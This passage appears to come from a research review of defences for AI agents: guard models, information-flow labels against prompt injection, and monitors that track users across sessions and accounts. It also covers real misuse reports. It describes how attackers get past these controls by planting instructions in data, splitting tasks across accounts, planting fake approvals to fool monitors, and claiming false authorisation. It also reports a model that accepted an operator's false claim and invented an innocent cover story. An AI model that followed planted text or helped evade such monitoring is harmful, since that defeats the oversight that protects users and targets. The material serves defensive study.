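Llama Guard often missed an unsafe step in the middle of a run and labeled the whole run safe, a natural mistake for a model trained mainly on single prompts and short dialogues. The third and fourth rows use the same small base model, so comparing them shows what training on whole runs can add.

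ATBench also favors AgentDoG, because the same procedure generated the benchmark and AgentDoG's training data, though with different tools. On ASSE-Safety, which other researchers built, AgentDoG caught only 77% of unsafe runs. ShieldAgent, an existing guard trained for agents, caught 90% but raised more false alarms. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also have an advantage on ATBench, since they were two of the four models that proposed its labels. People then reviewed all the runs on which the four models disagreed and a fifth of the rest.

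A version of AgentDoG gives a verdict and also identifies the source of the danger. It identified the correct source out of eight in 82% of unsafe runs, compared with 42% for GPT-5.2. Knowing the source could matter more than a few points of recall if it keeps an operator from blocking the victim of a planted instruction.

*TraceSafe* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that general models consistently beat specialised guards. It tested 13 general models and seven guards on more than 1,000 runs with tool calls. Performance correlated with skill at reading structured data (0.79) but hardly at all with resistance to jailbreaks. A guard that does well on ordinary safety tests may therefore be a poor choice for monitoring an agent. In the unified benchmark, though, changing the format of the runs changed the guards' AUC by less than 0.02, which suggests that those guards checked for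 the wrong thing rather than misread the format.

In tests by Chen and colleagues, longer runs didn't reduce accuracy. Detection improved at later steps, when the models could judge the agent's actions instead of relying on descriptions of its tools. This helps with catching harm eventually but is less useful for preventing it, because the clearest evidence comes late.

*AgentDoG* and its successor, *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), label a run as a whole, which suits auditing better than deciding whether to allow the next tool call. *ToolSafe* (2026) introduces TS-Guard, which judges each tool call. In a comparison by *StepGuard* (2026), AgentDoG did much better on whole runs than on single steps, while TS-Guard did better on single steps. An operator who wants to stop harmful actions in time and also find the runs that slipped through may need a different guard for each job.

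## Tracking where data came from as it moves between tools

Information-flow control, which computer scientists developed in the 1970s, uses a fixed rule to decide where data may go. Software around the agent labels each piece of data with its source and permitted readers, updates the labels as the agent works, and checks them against the rule before a tool acts. A guard model, by contrast, estimates whether an agent's behaviour looks harmful and can be wrong about any particular run.

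### Two labels and a rule for combining them

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) uses two labels for data. The integrity label records whether the data is trusted. A user's request normally counts as trusted, while a web page that anyone could have written does not. The confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data. For an email, the software can take this list from the sender and recipient fields.

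Anything the agent derives from two pieces of data inherits the restrictions on both. Let $I$ be 0 for trusted data and 1 for untrusted data, and let $R$ be the set of permitted readers. The combined label is

$$(I,R)=(\max(I_1,I_2),\;R_1\cap R_2).$$

A summary of two documents is trusted only if both documents are, and only people who may read both may read the summary. The software can't determine exactly which parts of the conversation shaped a model's output, so it treats everything the model writes as derived from the whole conversation.

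Before a tool sends data out, the software checks the label against a policy. One common policy lets the data go to a set of recipients $Q$ if

$$I=0\quad\text{or}\quad Q\subseteq R,$$

which means that either nothing untrusted has influenced the agent or every recipient may read the data anyway. A stricter policy requires both.

### A file, a web page and an email

Suppose Maya asks an agent to compare her department's draft budget with market prices and email a summary. Only Maya and her colleague Tom may read the budget. The agent opens the budget, reads a web page by an unknown author, and prepares an email to an address outside the company.

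| Step | Label on the new data | Label on the conversation afterwards | Could the agent now email the outside address? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya makes her request | Trusted, anyone | Trusted, anyone | Yes |
| Agent reads the budget | Trusted, Maya and Tom | Trusted, Maya and Tom | Yes |
| Agent reads the web page | Untrusted, anyone | Untrusted, Maya and Tom | Only if Maya approves |

The email fails both halves of the policy, so the software blocks it or asks Maya. If the agent had read only the budget, the policy would have treated the email as Maya's own decision. If it had read only the web page, there would have been no secret to leak. An email to Tom would pass even after the agent had read both, and the page might have prompted that email, so the policy limits what an attack can achieve but doesn't always prevent one.

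The check uses only the labels and never reads the text, so it would stop the email even though each of these steps looks ordinary and the email might be a polite one-page summary. An encoded copy of the budget would have the same label as the budget, so the software wouldn't need to decode it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, makes the general point that unsafe behaviour "can arise from influence, not content alone". The drawback is that this simple version would also stop the email if Maya had typed the address herself.

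### Writing the plan before reading anything

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that keeps untrusted text away from its planning model. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. A second, quarantined model has no tools and extracts information from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its sources and permitted readers.

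In one example, the plan is to read a chat channel, have the quarantined model find Bob's email address in the messages, and send him the time of a meeting. An instruction hidden in the channel can't add a step, because the planning model never receives the messages, but it could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address. So CaMeL also checks each tool call against a policy, which might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source.

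Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes, but can't create a new one. This guarantee doesn't make the results correct. Costa and colleagues point out that an email could still instruct a quarantined model to return an empty summary.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, tested CaMeL's released code on AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The code had to be adapted to the test, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that task completion fell by up to 30% in the original CaMeL and Microsoft evaluations. Some loss is inherent in the design, because a plan written in advance can't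 handle a request such as "do whatever is on my to-do list" if the list could contain anything.

### Letting the planner look

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, plans one step at a time. It hides untrusted results from the planning model. The planning model can open them if necessary, but the conversation then becomes untrusted. It can also have a quarantined model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may let the agent act on a yes-or-no answer, because one bit is too little to carry an attacker's instructions.

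The table shows the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks that agents based on GPT-4o completed.

| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

In the second row, labels spread, so one untrusted email restricts everything the agent does afterwards, even if the email was harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case, in which every piece of data ends up with every label, "label explosion". Hiding untrusted text recovers part of the loss, except in travel, where the policies already allowed many of the tools and GPT-4o struggled with the hidden values. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

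Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With them, no attack succeeded against either agent. But the researchers had marked a field as untrusted whenever an attack in the benchmark used it, and an operator has no list of the fields that attacks will use. The result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but the test didn't measure how often an operator would label fields correctly.

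Kolluri and colleagues, who include several of FIDES's designers, argue that task completion alone is an unfair measure. Companies that don't use labels often make a person approve every consequential action, and comparisons usually leave out that work. When the researchers counted approvals, an ordinary agent based on o3-mini could finish only 24% of AgentDojo tasks without human approval. FIDES finished 50%, and a new version that takes the policies into account when planning finished 59%.

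The new version can also ask the user to vouch for data instead of approving each action. If a harmless email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once rather than approve ten tool calls. But a user who vouches for an email with a hidden instruction removes the protection for everything that follows.

### Measurements on a current agent

Microsoft has since added FIDES to its Agent Framework for developers (*Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026). *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to agents that run shell commands, which can open files, start programs and contact websites. The text of a command doesn't reliably show what it will do, so Flowsh monitors the files each command opens and the sites it contacts. It checks each network request before sending it and holds back changes to files until they pass its checks.

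The researchers tested it with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks, three times each. In one setting, an ideal approver blocked every action that an attack had influenced and allowed the rest. In the other, nobody could approve anything. The attack tests assumed the worst case, in which the attacker fully controls the model's output once the model has read the planted text.

| Protection | Tasks completed with approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed without approver | Successful attacks without approver |
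|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 96% | 6.7 | 94% | 51 of 51 |
| Standard sandbox | 76% | 5.7 | 76% | 3 of 39 |
| Strict sandbox | 47% | 0 | 47% | 0 of 39 |
| Flowsh | 88% | 1.2 | 59% | 0 of 40 |

A sandbox is a fixed list of files and sites that the agent may use. With an approver, Flowsh completed more tasks than either sandbox and needed far fewer approvals than the standard one. Without an approver, the standard sandbox completed more tasks than Flowsh, but it allowed three attacks to succeed.

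On tasks like Maya's, which combine secret and untrusted data, Flowsh completed 21 of 27 runs with an approver but only 6 of 27 without one. It completed all 24 of the other runs in each setting.

The ideal approver also makes the results look better than they would with real people. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve about 93% of requests and pay less attention as requests accumulate. Fewer requests might help. In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request for approval concerned the attack itself. But the researchers didn't test whether people would make better decisions with Flowsh's warnings.

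### Where labels get lost

A label protects data only while the software keeps them together. In *SPA*, Girrens and Wang (2026) give the example of an agent that saves a fraudulent invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday, when nothing in the new conversation looks untrusted. Their system stores the label with the invoice and restores the label when the agent uses the invoice again. Flowsh does the same for files.

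This protection also blocks legitimate tasks, because real work often depends on untrusted details, such as the account number on a genuine invoice. In tests by Girrens and Wang, label checks cut the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks completed from 53% to 29%.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent pasted text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as its user's words and emailed the outsider.

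The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and data separately, with the labels attached. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the fix. Few of the benchmark's attacks exploited the gap between agents, but an attacker who knew about it could target it. The fix made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

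This kind of fix isn't available once data moves to a system that doesn't use the labels. Under Flowsh's example settings, an agent that has read only trusted data is allowed to upload a private file to a website. If it downloads the file in a later session, the copy loses the original's list of permitted readers and gets the website's label, which is untrusted but public.

Agents that work from screenshots are harder to protect, because a click has no fixed meaning for a policy to check. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to these agents by having the planner prepare branches for what might appear on the screen. The adapted system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard test. An attacker couldn't add steps to the plan, but could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicked it while following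 the plan.

### Who writes the policies

Someone has to decide which sources to trust, who may read what, and which actions need a check. Girrens and Wang observe that CaMeL's policies can express detailed rules, but that its guarantees depend on every tool's policy being correct and complete. Kim and colleagues limit Flowsh's settings to labels and permitted destinations, partly to reduce mistakes. Costa and colleagues suggest that software could mark a document as trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions, but warn that relying on classifiers this way could weaken the guarantee.

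FIDES blocks forbidden transfers of data, but even under a correct policy, someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer part of a secret. Costa and colleagues chose not to close this gap because doing so would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential.

### A user who splits the task

CaMeL, FIDES and Flowsh are designed to protect a trusted user from outsiders. If the user splits up a harmful task, these systems still treat the requests, and the actions based on them, as trusted. An employee who falsifies an audit by editing records in small steps may never move data anywhere forbidden. Dangerous knowledge from the model's training has no restricted label, so the answers to a chemistry question split into parts would pass the systems' checks.

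Labels can help prevent one kind of split task, the theft of data already labeled as restricted. If an employee has an agent copy customer records into a file over several sessions, Flowsh keeps the restrictions on the file throughout. The usual policy would still let a trusted user send the file out. Kim and colleagues say an operator can remove this exception, though users would then face more approval requests. Someone other than the employee would have to handle those requests, because an employee stealing the records would approve the transfer.

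Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules about the order of steps, since CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time. A security team could require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, and the software would reject any plan without that step before running it. Similar rules could forbid a harmful sequence of permitted actions if someone had thought to write them. But the software checks each plan on its own, so a user could avoid such a rule by requesting each action separately.

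## Monitors that keep a memory across sessions and accounts

The simplest way to link requests that a user has spread over separate conversations is to keep a history for each account.

### One user's history

Brown and colleagues used the questions from their 2025 uplift experiments to test this kind of monitor. They first measured how well a guard model could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones when it saw one prompt at a time. The harmful prompts were pieces of the refused questions, and the harmless ones were pieces of ordinary WMDP questions. Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUC of 0.60 on these pieces, not much better than guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After training on a fifth of the data, it reached 0.76 and 0.89. A real defender would rarely have such close examples of an attack in advance, but the test was also harder than picking weapons questions out of everyday traffic,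 because the harmful and harmless questions cover similar subjects.

Showing the monitor a user's earlier questions should help, but a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. The monitor could be shown a rolling window of the most recent questions, or a buffer of the most suspicious ones, however old they are. Suppose a user asks 400 questions, ten of them suspicious and evenly spaced. A window of 100 questions holds 2.5 of the ten on average. A buffer with 30 places keeps all ten if at most 20 harmless questions are rated more suspicious than the lowest-rated of the ten.

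A weak scorer may not manage that. At an AUC of 0.76, an average of 24% of harmless questions score higher than a given harmful one, or about 94 of the 390 here. If the harmless questions were as hard to tell from harmful ones as those in the test, several of the ten harmful questions would probably miss the buffer. Everyday questions about recipes or travel should score much lower and leave more room in the buffer for the harmful ones.

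The buffer that Brown and colleagues tested held up to 30 questions, and users' histories ran from 10 to 400. The trained guard scored each question, and a model then read the stored ones, most suspicious first, and labelled the user harmful or benign. When the small guard read the stored questions, AUC rose from 0.76 on single prompts to 0.79. When Llama 3 70B, a much larger general model, read them, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The stored questions helped most when the model could work out what they had in common.

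The buffer also made flags more reliable when harmful questions were rare. At a threshold that caught 90% of harmful cases, 16% of the single-prompt guard's flags were correct when one question in ten was harmful, but only 1.5% when one in 100 was. With the buffer, between 13% and 19% of flags were correct, even when only one question in 4,000 was harmful. The paper's table calls the share of flags that were wrong a false-positive rate, but it isn't the share of harmless users who get flagged. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who asks enough harmless questions can still drive up false alarms.

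### Choosing what to remember

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a buffer is still necessary now that some models can read hundreds of sessions at once. The test used 26 simulated attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless cases, half of which resembled attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged either each session separately, the full log of all sessions, or a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked messages. In a harder version, another model had reworded sessions that looked suspicious by themselves.

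| What the model reads | Attacks caught, original (of 26) | Attacks caught, reworded (of 26) | False alarms on cases resembling attacks (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 7 |
| 50-place buffer | 25 | 19 | 3 |

Every log fitted within the model's limit, so the model had all the evidence when it missed attacks. Removing most of the harmless messages made the rest easier to interpret. But the test is small, and the buffer's lead on reworded attacks comes from six cases. The model also had different instructions when it read the buffer, which may explain part of the gain. Azarafrooz works for a security company, Intrinsec AI.

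If a buffer ranks messages by suspicion, many copies of one suspicious message can push out the others. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) proposes recording what a user has obtained instead of storing the messages. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack needs. For phishing, the list might include a fake login page, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a model reads the assistant's outputs and marks which components they contain.

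The user's inventory is the union of these marks. If an attack needs four components and the first session produces only the first, the inventory is 1000. A later session that produces the third changes it to 1010, and repeating either session changes nothing. The monitor raises an alarm when the inventory contains a chosen fraction of the listed components.

Isak and Dressman compared this inventory with a 20-place buffer and a monitor that judged each session separately. Their percentages match a test with 168 attacks, in which the separate-session monitor caught 75, the buffer 121 and the inventory 126. About 95% of each one's flags were correct. Most of the gain came from having any memory across sessions, and a difference of five attacks is too small to show that the inventory is better than the buffer.

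The inventory did lose less recall under heavy repetition. When the researchers filled the histories with 25 copies of one session, recall fell from 59% to 43% for the buffer and from 73% to 66% for the inventory. Results with fewer copies were erratic. At 15 copies, recall was 71% for the buffer and 62% for the inventory.

The inventory can detect only attacks that experts have broken down in advance. It also never shrinks, so an honest web developer could build a login page in March, write an email template in June, and gradually resemble a phisher. The harmless cases in the test were public chatbot conversations and failed attack attempts, so the test doesn't show how often this would happen over years of ordinary work.

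### Matching requests from different accounts

Someone who opens a new account for each piece starts with an empty buffer and an empty inventory every time. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, address this by grouping requests according to their content, regardless of which account sent them. The monitor handles each request in five steps:

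1. A local monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and rates how suspicious they are from 0 to 1.
2. An embedding model converts the same text into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts about similar tasks get similar lists.
3. The system compares the list with the centre of each existing cluster of requests. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
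4. The cluster stores the request with its score, removes duplicates and ranks what remains by suspicion.
5. If the request scores high enough, or if the cluster has gathered enough evidence from other sessions, a second model reads the request with the most suspicious stored ones and decides whether to refuse it.

A cluster can trigger the last step even if none of its requests would do so alone. Suppose a single request needs a score of 0.8 for review, while a cluster needs its three highest scores to add up to at least 1.3. Three accounts send related requests that score 0.4, 0.45 and 0.5. A local monitor with the 0.8 threshold would let all three through, but their total of 1.35 sends them to the second model. In the actual system, a minimum number of stored requests must also reach a certain score, so that one high-scoring request doesn't get the whole cluster flagged.

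The clusters keep the comparison cheap. If each list contains $d$ numbers and there are $M$ clusters, the cost of handling a request is

$$O(1)+O(dM+M\log M)+qC.$$

The first term is the local monitor's computation. The second covers comparing the request with every cluster and sorting the results. $C$ is the computation for the second model's review, and $q$ is 1 if the request needs a review and 0 otherwise. The number of past transcripts doesn't appear in the formula because the system compares the request with cluster centres instead of individual transcripts.

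With lists of 1,000 numbers and 5,000 clusters, comparing a request with every cluster takes 5 million multiplications. Comparing it with a million past transcripts would take a billion, and comparing all the transcripts with one another to regroup them would take about 500 trillion. Using clusters reduces the computation only if there are far fewer clusters than transcripts, and very varied traffic would need more clusters. In the tests, about 99% of requests took little longer than with the local monitor alone, and the delay fell mainly on the few that needed a review.

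### Results on simulated traffic

The researchers tested the monitor on 50 hacking exercises. In each, a weaker model supervised GPT-5.2 agents that worked on parts of the exercise in separate conversations. The monitor saw only these conversations from each attack. The researchers hid the attacks among records of coding agents and web assistants doing harmless work, with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. They repeated the test five times with different harmless conversations. GPT-4.1 mini did all the judging.

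A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused at least one of its harmful requests. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Local | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, range of settings | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
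| 100 | Local | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Local, lower threshold | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The stateful monitor caught more campaigns than the local monitor with the same number of false alarms, and could catch as many with about half the false alarms. The local monitor still did fairly well, partly because one refusal anywhere in a campaign counted as catching it. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the stateful monitor caught five or six more of the 50 exercises. Repeating the test with new background traffic doesn't show how the result would change with different attacks.

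Split campaigns also became harder to detect as harmless traffic grew. With 10 harmless conversations per harmful one, the monitor in some settings caught as many as 87% of campaigns with a false-positive rate of at most 3.1%. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, catching 85% required a false-positive rate of 4.3%.

The paper also claims faster detection, but that result is less clear. It counts the turns an attacker takes before the monitor refuses one, and counts a missed campaign at its full length. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the figure was 37.2 turns for the local monitor and 25.4 for the stateful one. This is a 32% reduction, which the paper gives as 30% or 31%.

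At those settings, however, the stateful monitor caught 85.0% of campaigns and the local one caught only 68.3%. Catching more campaigns lowers the average number of turns even if the monitor doesn't catch any one campaign sooner, so the reduction probably reflects both more detections and earlier ones. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues don't give the local monitor's false-positive rate at that setting. They also call the measure TTD99 in one place and TTD90 in another, and explain neither number. The false-positive rates of 4.30% and 9.01% at equal recall are better evidence that the memory helps.

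### What the red team changed

Six people then spent two months trying to get past successive versions of the monitor. They could see its scores and clusters, and made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user IDs. They found that if parts of one attack were worded differently enough, the monitor could put them in neighbouring clusters, which split up the evidence again and delayed a review. The researchers changed the monitor to check each request against several related clusters instead of only the closest one.

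The red team also found that ambiguous requests stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. In response, the researchers made each cluster remove duplicates, rank its contents and pass only the most suspicious items to the second model.

Attackers can also target that second model, because it reads text they wrote. Some red teamers planted fake approvals and fake classifier results in their conversations to mislead it. The monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions, or 82%.

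The memory helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which the researchers hadn't expected. People developing a jailbreak try many variations, often from different accounts, and the variations resemble one another. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. More history within the same conversation helped at first but made little difference after several thousand words. But the red team kept returning to the same set of exercises, so their sessions may have been easier to match than those of an attacker with one target and few attempts.

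### A million harmless conversations

Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations and 100 campaigns, and both monitors perform as they did at the 1.47% false-positive rate.

| | Local monitor | Stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigns caught | 55 | 66 |
| Harmless conversations wrongly refused | 14,700 | 14,700 |
| Wrong refusals per campaign caught | 267 | 223 |

With the memory, the service catches 11 more campaigns without raising more false alarms, but it still disrupts 223 harmless conversations for every campaign it catches. To disrupt only one per campaign, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.007%, less than a two-hundredth of the rate in the test. A provider could send flagged conversations to human reviewers instead of refusing requests automatically, but the reviewers would have to check 14,700 false alarms.

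Even these figures are probably optimistic. If each campaign involves about five conversations, one in 2,000 conversations is harmful, compared with one in 100 in the hardest test. The monitor's performance worsened when that share fell from one in 10 to one in 100, and it would probably worsen further at one in 2,000.

The harmless traffic in the test was also easier to tell apart from attacks than real traffic would be. It came from coding and web tasks, while a real service has security professionals whose honest work looks like parts of an attack. The test's policy forbids hacking exercises, although many people use them to learn. An attack counted as "caught" when the monitor refused one request, but the attacker may already have the other pieces by then, or may ask again from another account.

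### When honest users want the same pieces

The content of requests helps link accounts only if attackers ask for different things from other users. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied cases where attackers and other users ask for the same things. They built 91 programming tasks that models refuse as a whole but that divide into 365 acceptable pieces. They then collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and ran the resulting code to check that each request produced the same function.

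The researchers required a defence to refuse at most 1% of these matching requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. They tried ten policies, including a version of the clustering monitor from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues. They also tried *TwinGate* (2026), which doesn't use account information. It looks for earlier requests with a similar purpose and applies the decisions made on them. Another policy was given the exact piece that each request would supply, which is information no real monitor would have. None of the ten stopped the attacks within both limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

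Suppose ten honest users and one attacker each request the same function, and the attacker needs it to finish a harmful program. If nothing distinguishes the eleven requests, the provider can be sure of stopping the attacker only by refusing them all. It could instead toss a coin and refuse all eleven on heads. The attack would then succeed half the time, at an average cost of five wrongly refused requests. In general, if $B$ is the average number of honest requests the provider is willing to refuse and $D$ is the number of honest requests for the necessary piece that the fewest honest users want, the lowest success rate it can achieve against one such task is

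$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right).$$

More computing power doesn't improve this trade-off, because the requests contain no information about who will combine the answers. The provider's records could be identical whether three accounts belong to one attacker or to three strangers.

If honest users return through accounts the provider recognises and the attacker always uses new ones, the provider can be strict with new accounts while rarely inconveniencing honest users. This advantage disappears if many honest users are also new. Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If an attack needs three pieces and each request has an independent 50% chance of getting through, the attacker succeeds 12.5% of the time with one attempt at each piece and 91% of the time with up to five attempts at each.

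These results are compatible with the gains that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues measured. The attacks in that study shared features that ordinary coding work lacked, whereas Sun and colleagues gave every piece of an attack harmless counterparts. Real traffic is probably somewhere in between, and the right limit on false alarms depends on how often harmless requests match pieces of an attack. If only one in 1,000 did, a provider could refuse every matching request and disrupt just 0.1% of harmless traffic, but the refusals would repeatedly fall on the same people, such as security researchers.

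### Other evidence that accounts belong together

Writing style and work habits may help link sessions when the subject of the requests doesn't. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider an outsider who plants instructions in several of a company's agents, each run by a different team. Their system compares pairs of sessions, giving a weight of 0.6 to patterns of tool use and 0.4 to writing style. Timing didn't help in their data and has a weight of zero. The system distinguished same-campaign pairs from other pairs with an AUC of 0.82, while detectors designed for single sessions did little better than chance.

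An AUC of 0.82 is too low for searching all traffic. A thousand sessions form 499,500 pairs, and a campaign of five sessions accounts for only ten of them. On average, about 90,000 unrelated pairs would outrank a given related pair. If other monitors had already narrowed the search to 50 suspicious sessions, the number would be about 220. Park and colleagues therefore intend the system to run after other monitors have judged the individual sessions. They didn't test it against an attacker who could see the scores and adapt to them.

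Providers can also make new accounts harder to obtain. Brown and colleagues (2025) point out that each new account may require another payment method or identity check, and that frequent switching can look unusual. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence or controls beyond the requests, such as reliable identities, a cost for each new account or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks raise privacy objections, and they don't cover models an attacker uses elsewhere.

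## What recovered logs and company reports show about real misuse

Researchers designed the attacks in all of these tests, so they chose how to divide the work and how much each piece revealed. Evidence about real attackers comes mainly from AI companies, which investigate the accounts they ban, and from chat logs that attackers leave where others can find them.

### An espionage campaign run through sub-agents

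In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company blames a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The attackers built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The program divided each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The program kept track of the attack and combined the results across sessions, so the instances lacked the wider context.

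The attackers also told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play the key to getting Claude to take part, so splitting the work might not have been enough without it. The report does not separate the effects of the two tactics.

The campaign went on long enough to trigger detection, and investigators then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as they found them. The report only sketches how they connected the accounts. It cites the speed, volume and pattern of requests as evidence that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, rather than to explain those connections. At its peak the campaign sent thousands of requests, several per second, which no person could do by hand. A monitor can measure the request rate without reading any content, though ordinary coding agents also work faster than people.

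The work was less divided than the design suggests, because Claude kept notes throughout on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and how far each attack had got, so that operators could resume later or hand over to colleagues. Anyone who read those notes would have had much less to piece together. The report doesn't state whether the investigators relied on them.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares this espionage group with other attackers among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, and gives it the maximum risk score of 100. The group used 30 hacking techniques from a standard catalogue, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk attackers used more than 30. Across all the accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (0.27). The espionage group stood out because its agents chained the techniques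 together with little human help, and the catalogue has no entry for that. The risk score is Anthropic's own, so it partly reflects what the company already considers dangerous.

### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini save records on the user's computer. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of attackers' records. The attackers had exposed them online by mistake, Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*). These records can include evidence that an AI company can't see, such as work with a competitor's model, the finished software and stolen data.

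Splitting risky work across sessions and files was one of several effective ways past the models' safeguards. Claiming to own the target was among the most common. Other attackers described their work as a hacking competition or a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report security flaws. One saved a blanket claim of permission in the assistant's memory so that it applied to every later session.

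A false claim can work even when the model has seen evidence against it. One operator wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses, and the model objected that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. The operator replied that they were former users of the operator's own website. The model accepted this and invented an innocent explanation for why some of the lists had other companies' names. Talos found public complaints from 2009 to 2011 that the site had harvested its users' address books. To catch this, a monitor would have needed to doubt the user or check the claim. A longer memory wouldn't have helped, because the suspicious names were already in the record.

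Some attackers didn't split their work at all. A Chinese-speaking operator who sought unpaid access to AI services and live camera feeds had an assistant carry out more than 4,200 tool actions in two sessions. In another case, a novice asked for software to flood websites with traffic, supposedly to test a home network. The model had already written the basic tool when it began to object, as it became clear that the novice controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. In both cases, a single conversation contained plenty of evidence of misuse.

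The clearest example in the logs of splitting is Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that ran whole operations unattended. It used 15 written playbooks and more than a dozen agents with different roles, none of which had the full objective. Its operators broke into several organisations, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted. Talos considers the division of work the toolkit's main method of evasion. It also acknowledges that such tools have legitimate uses in security testing, and that logs often don't show whether a client authorised the work.

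Talos gives many figures for individual cases but doesn't say how many attackers it studied or how many used each method, so "among the most common" can't be turned into a percentage. In the Axios interview, Biasini advised companies not to trust the models' safeguards and to build their own protections. The logs give some support to that advice, but Cisco sells security products and benefits if companies follow it.

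### What tied the accounts together

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One Iranian attacker used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user, to build spyware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. The safeguards worked "less consistently" when the attacker broke the work into harmless-looking web development tasks and spread them over later, smaller sessions.

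This is the closest real-world counterpart to DecompBench, where refusals nearly disappeared once researchers split the tasks. But Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split requests and no total for the openly malicious ones, so we don't know how much splitting the requests changed the refusal rate. Anthropic also doesn't say what exposed the attacker or connected the 16 organisations.

The report gives more detail about an influence operation that Anthropic links to an exiled Iranian opposition group. The operators impersonated a real activist in live conversations and built profiles of people inside Iran. Their accounts shared no infrastructure and showed no visible coordination, but they all used the same agent platform, and every workspace contained the same playbook. The workspaces' memory files listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts. Monitors that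 cluster requests from different accounts by content look for this kind of similarity, although here human investigators made the connection.

Automation can also make accounts resemble one another. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but always used the same script to request 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic expects this person to return with new accounts and has built detectors for the operation's patterns.

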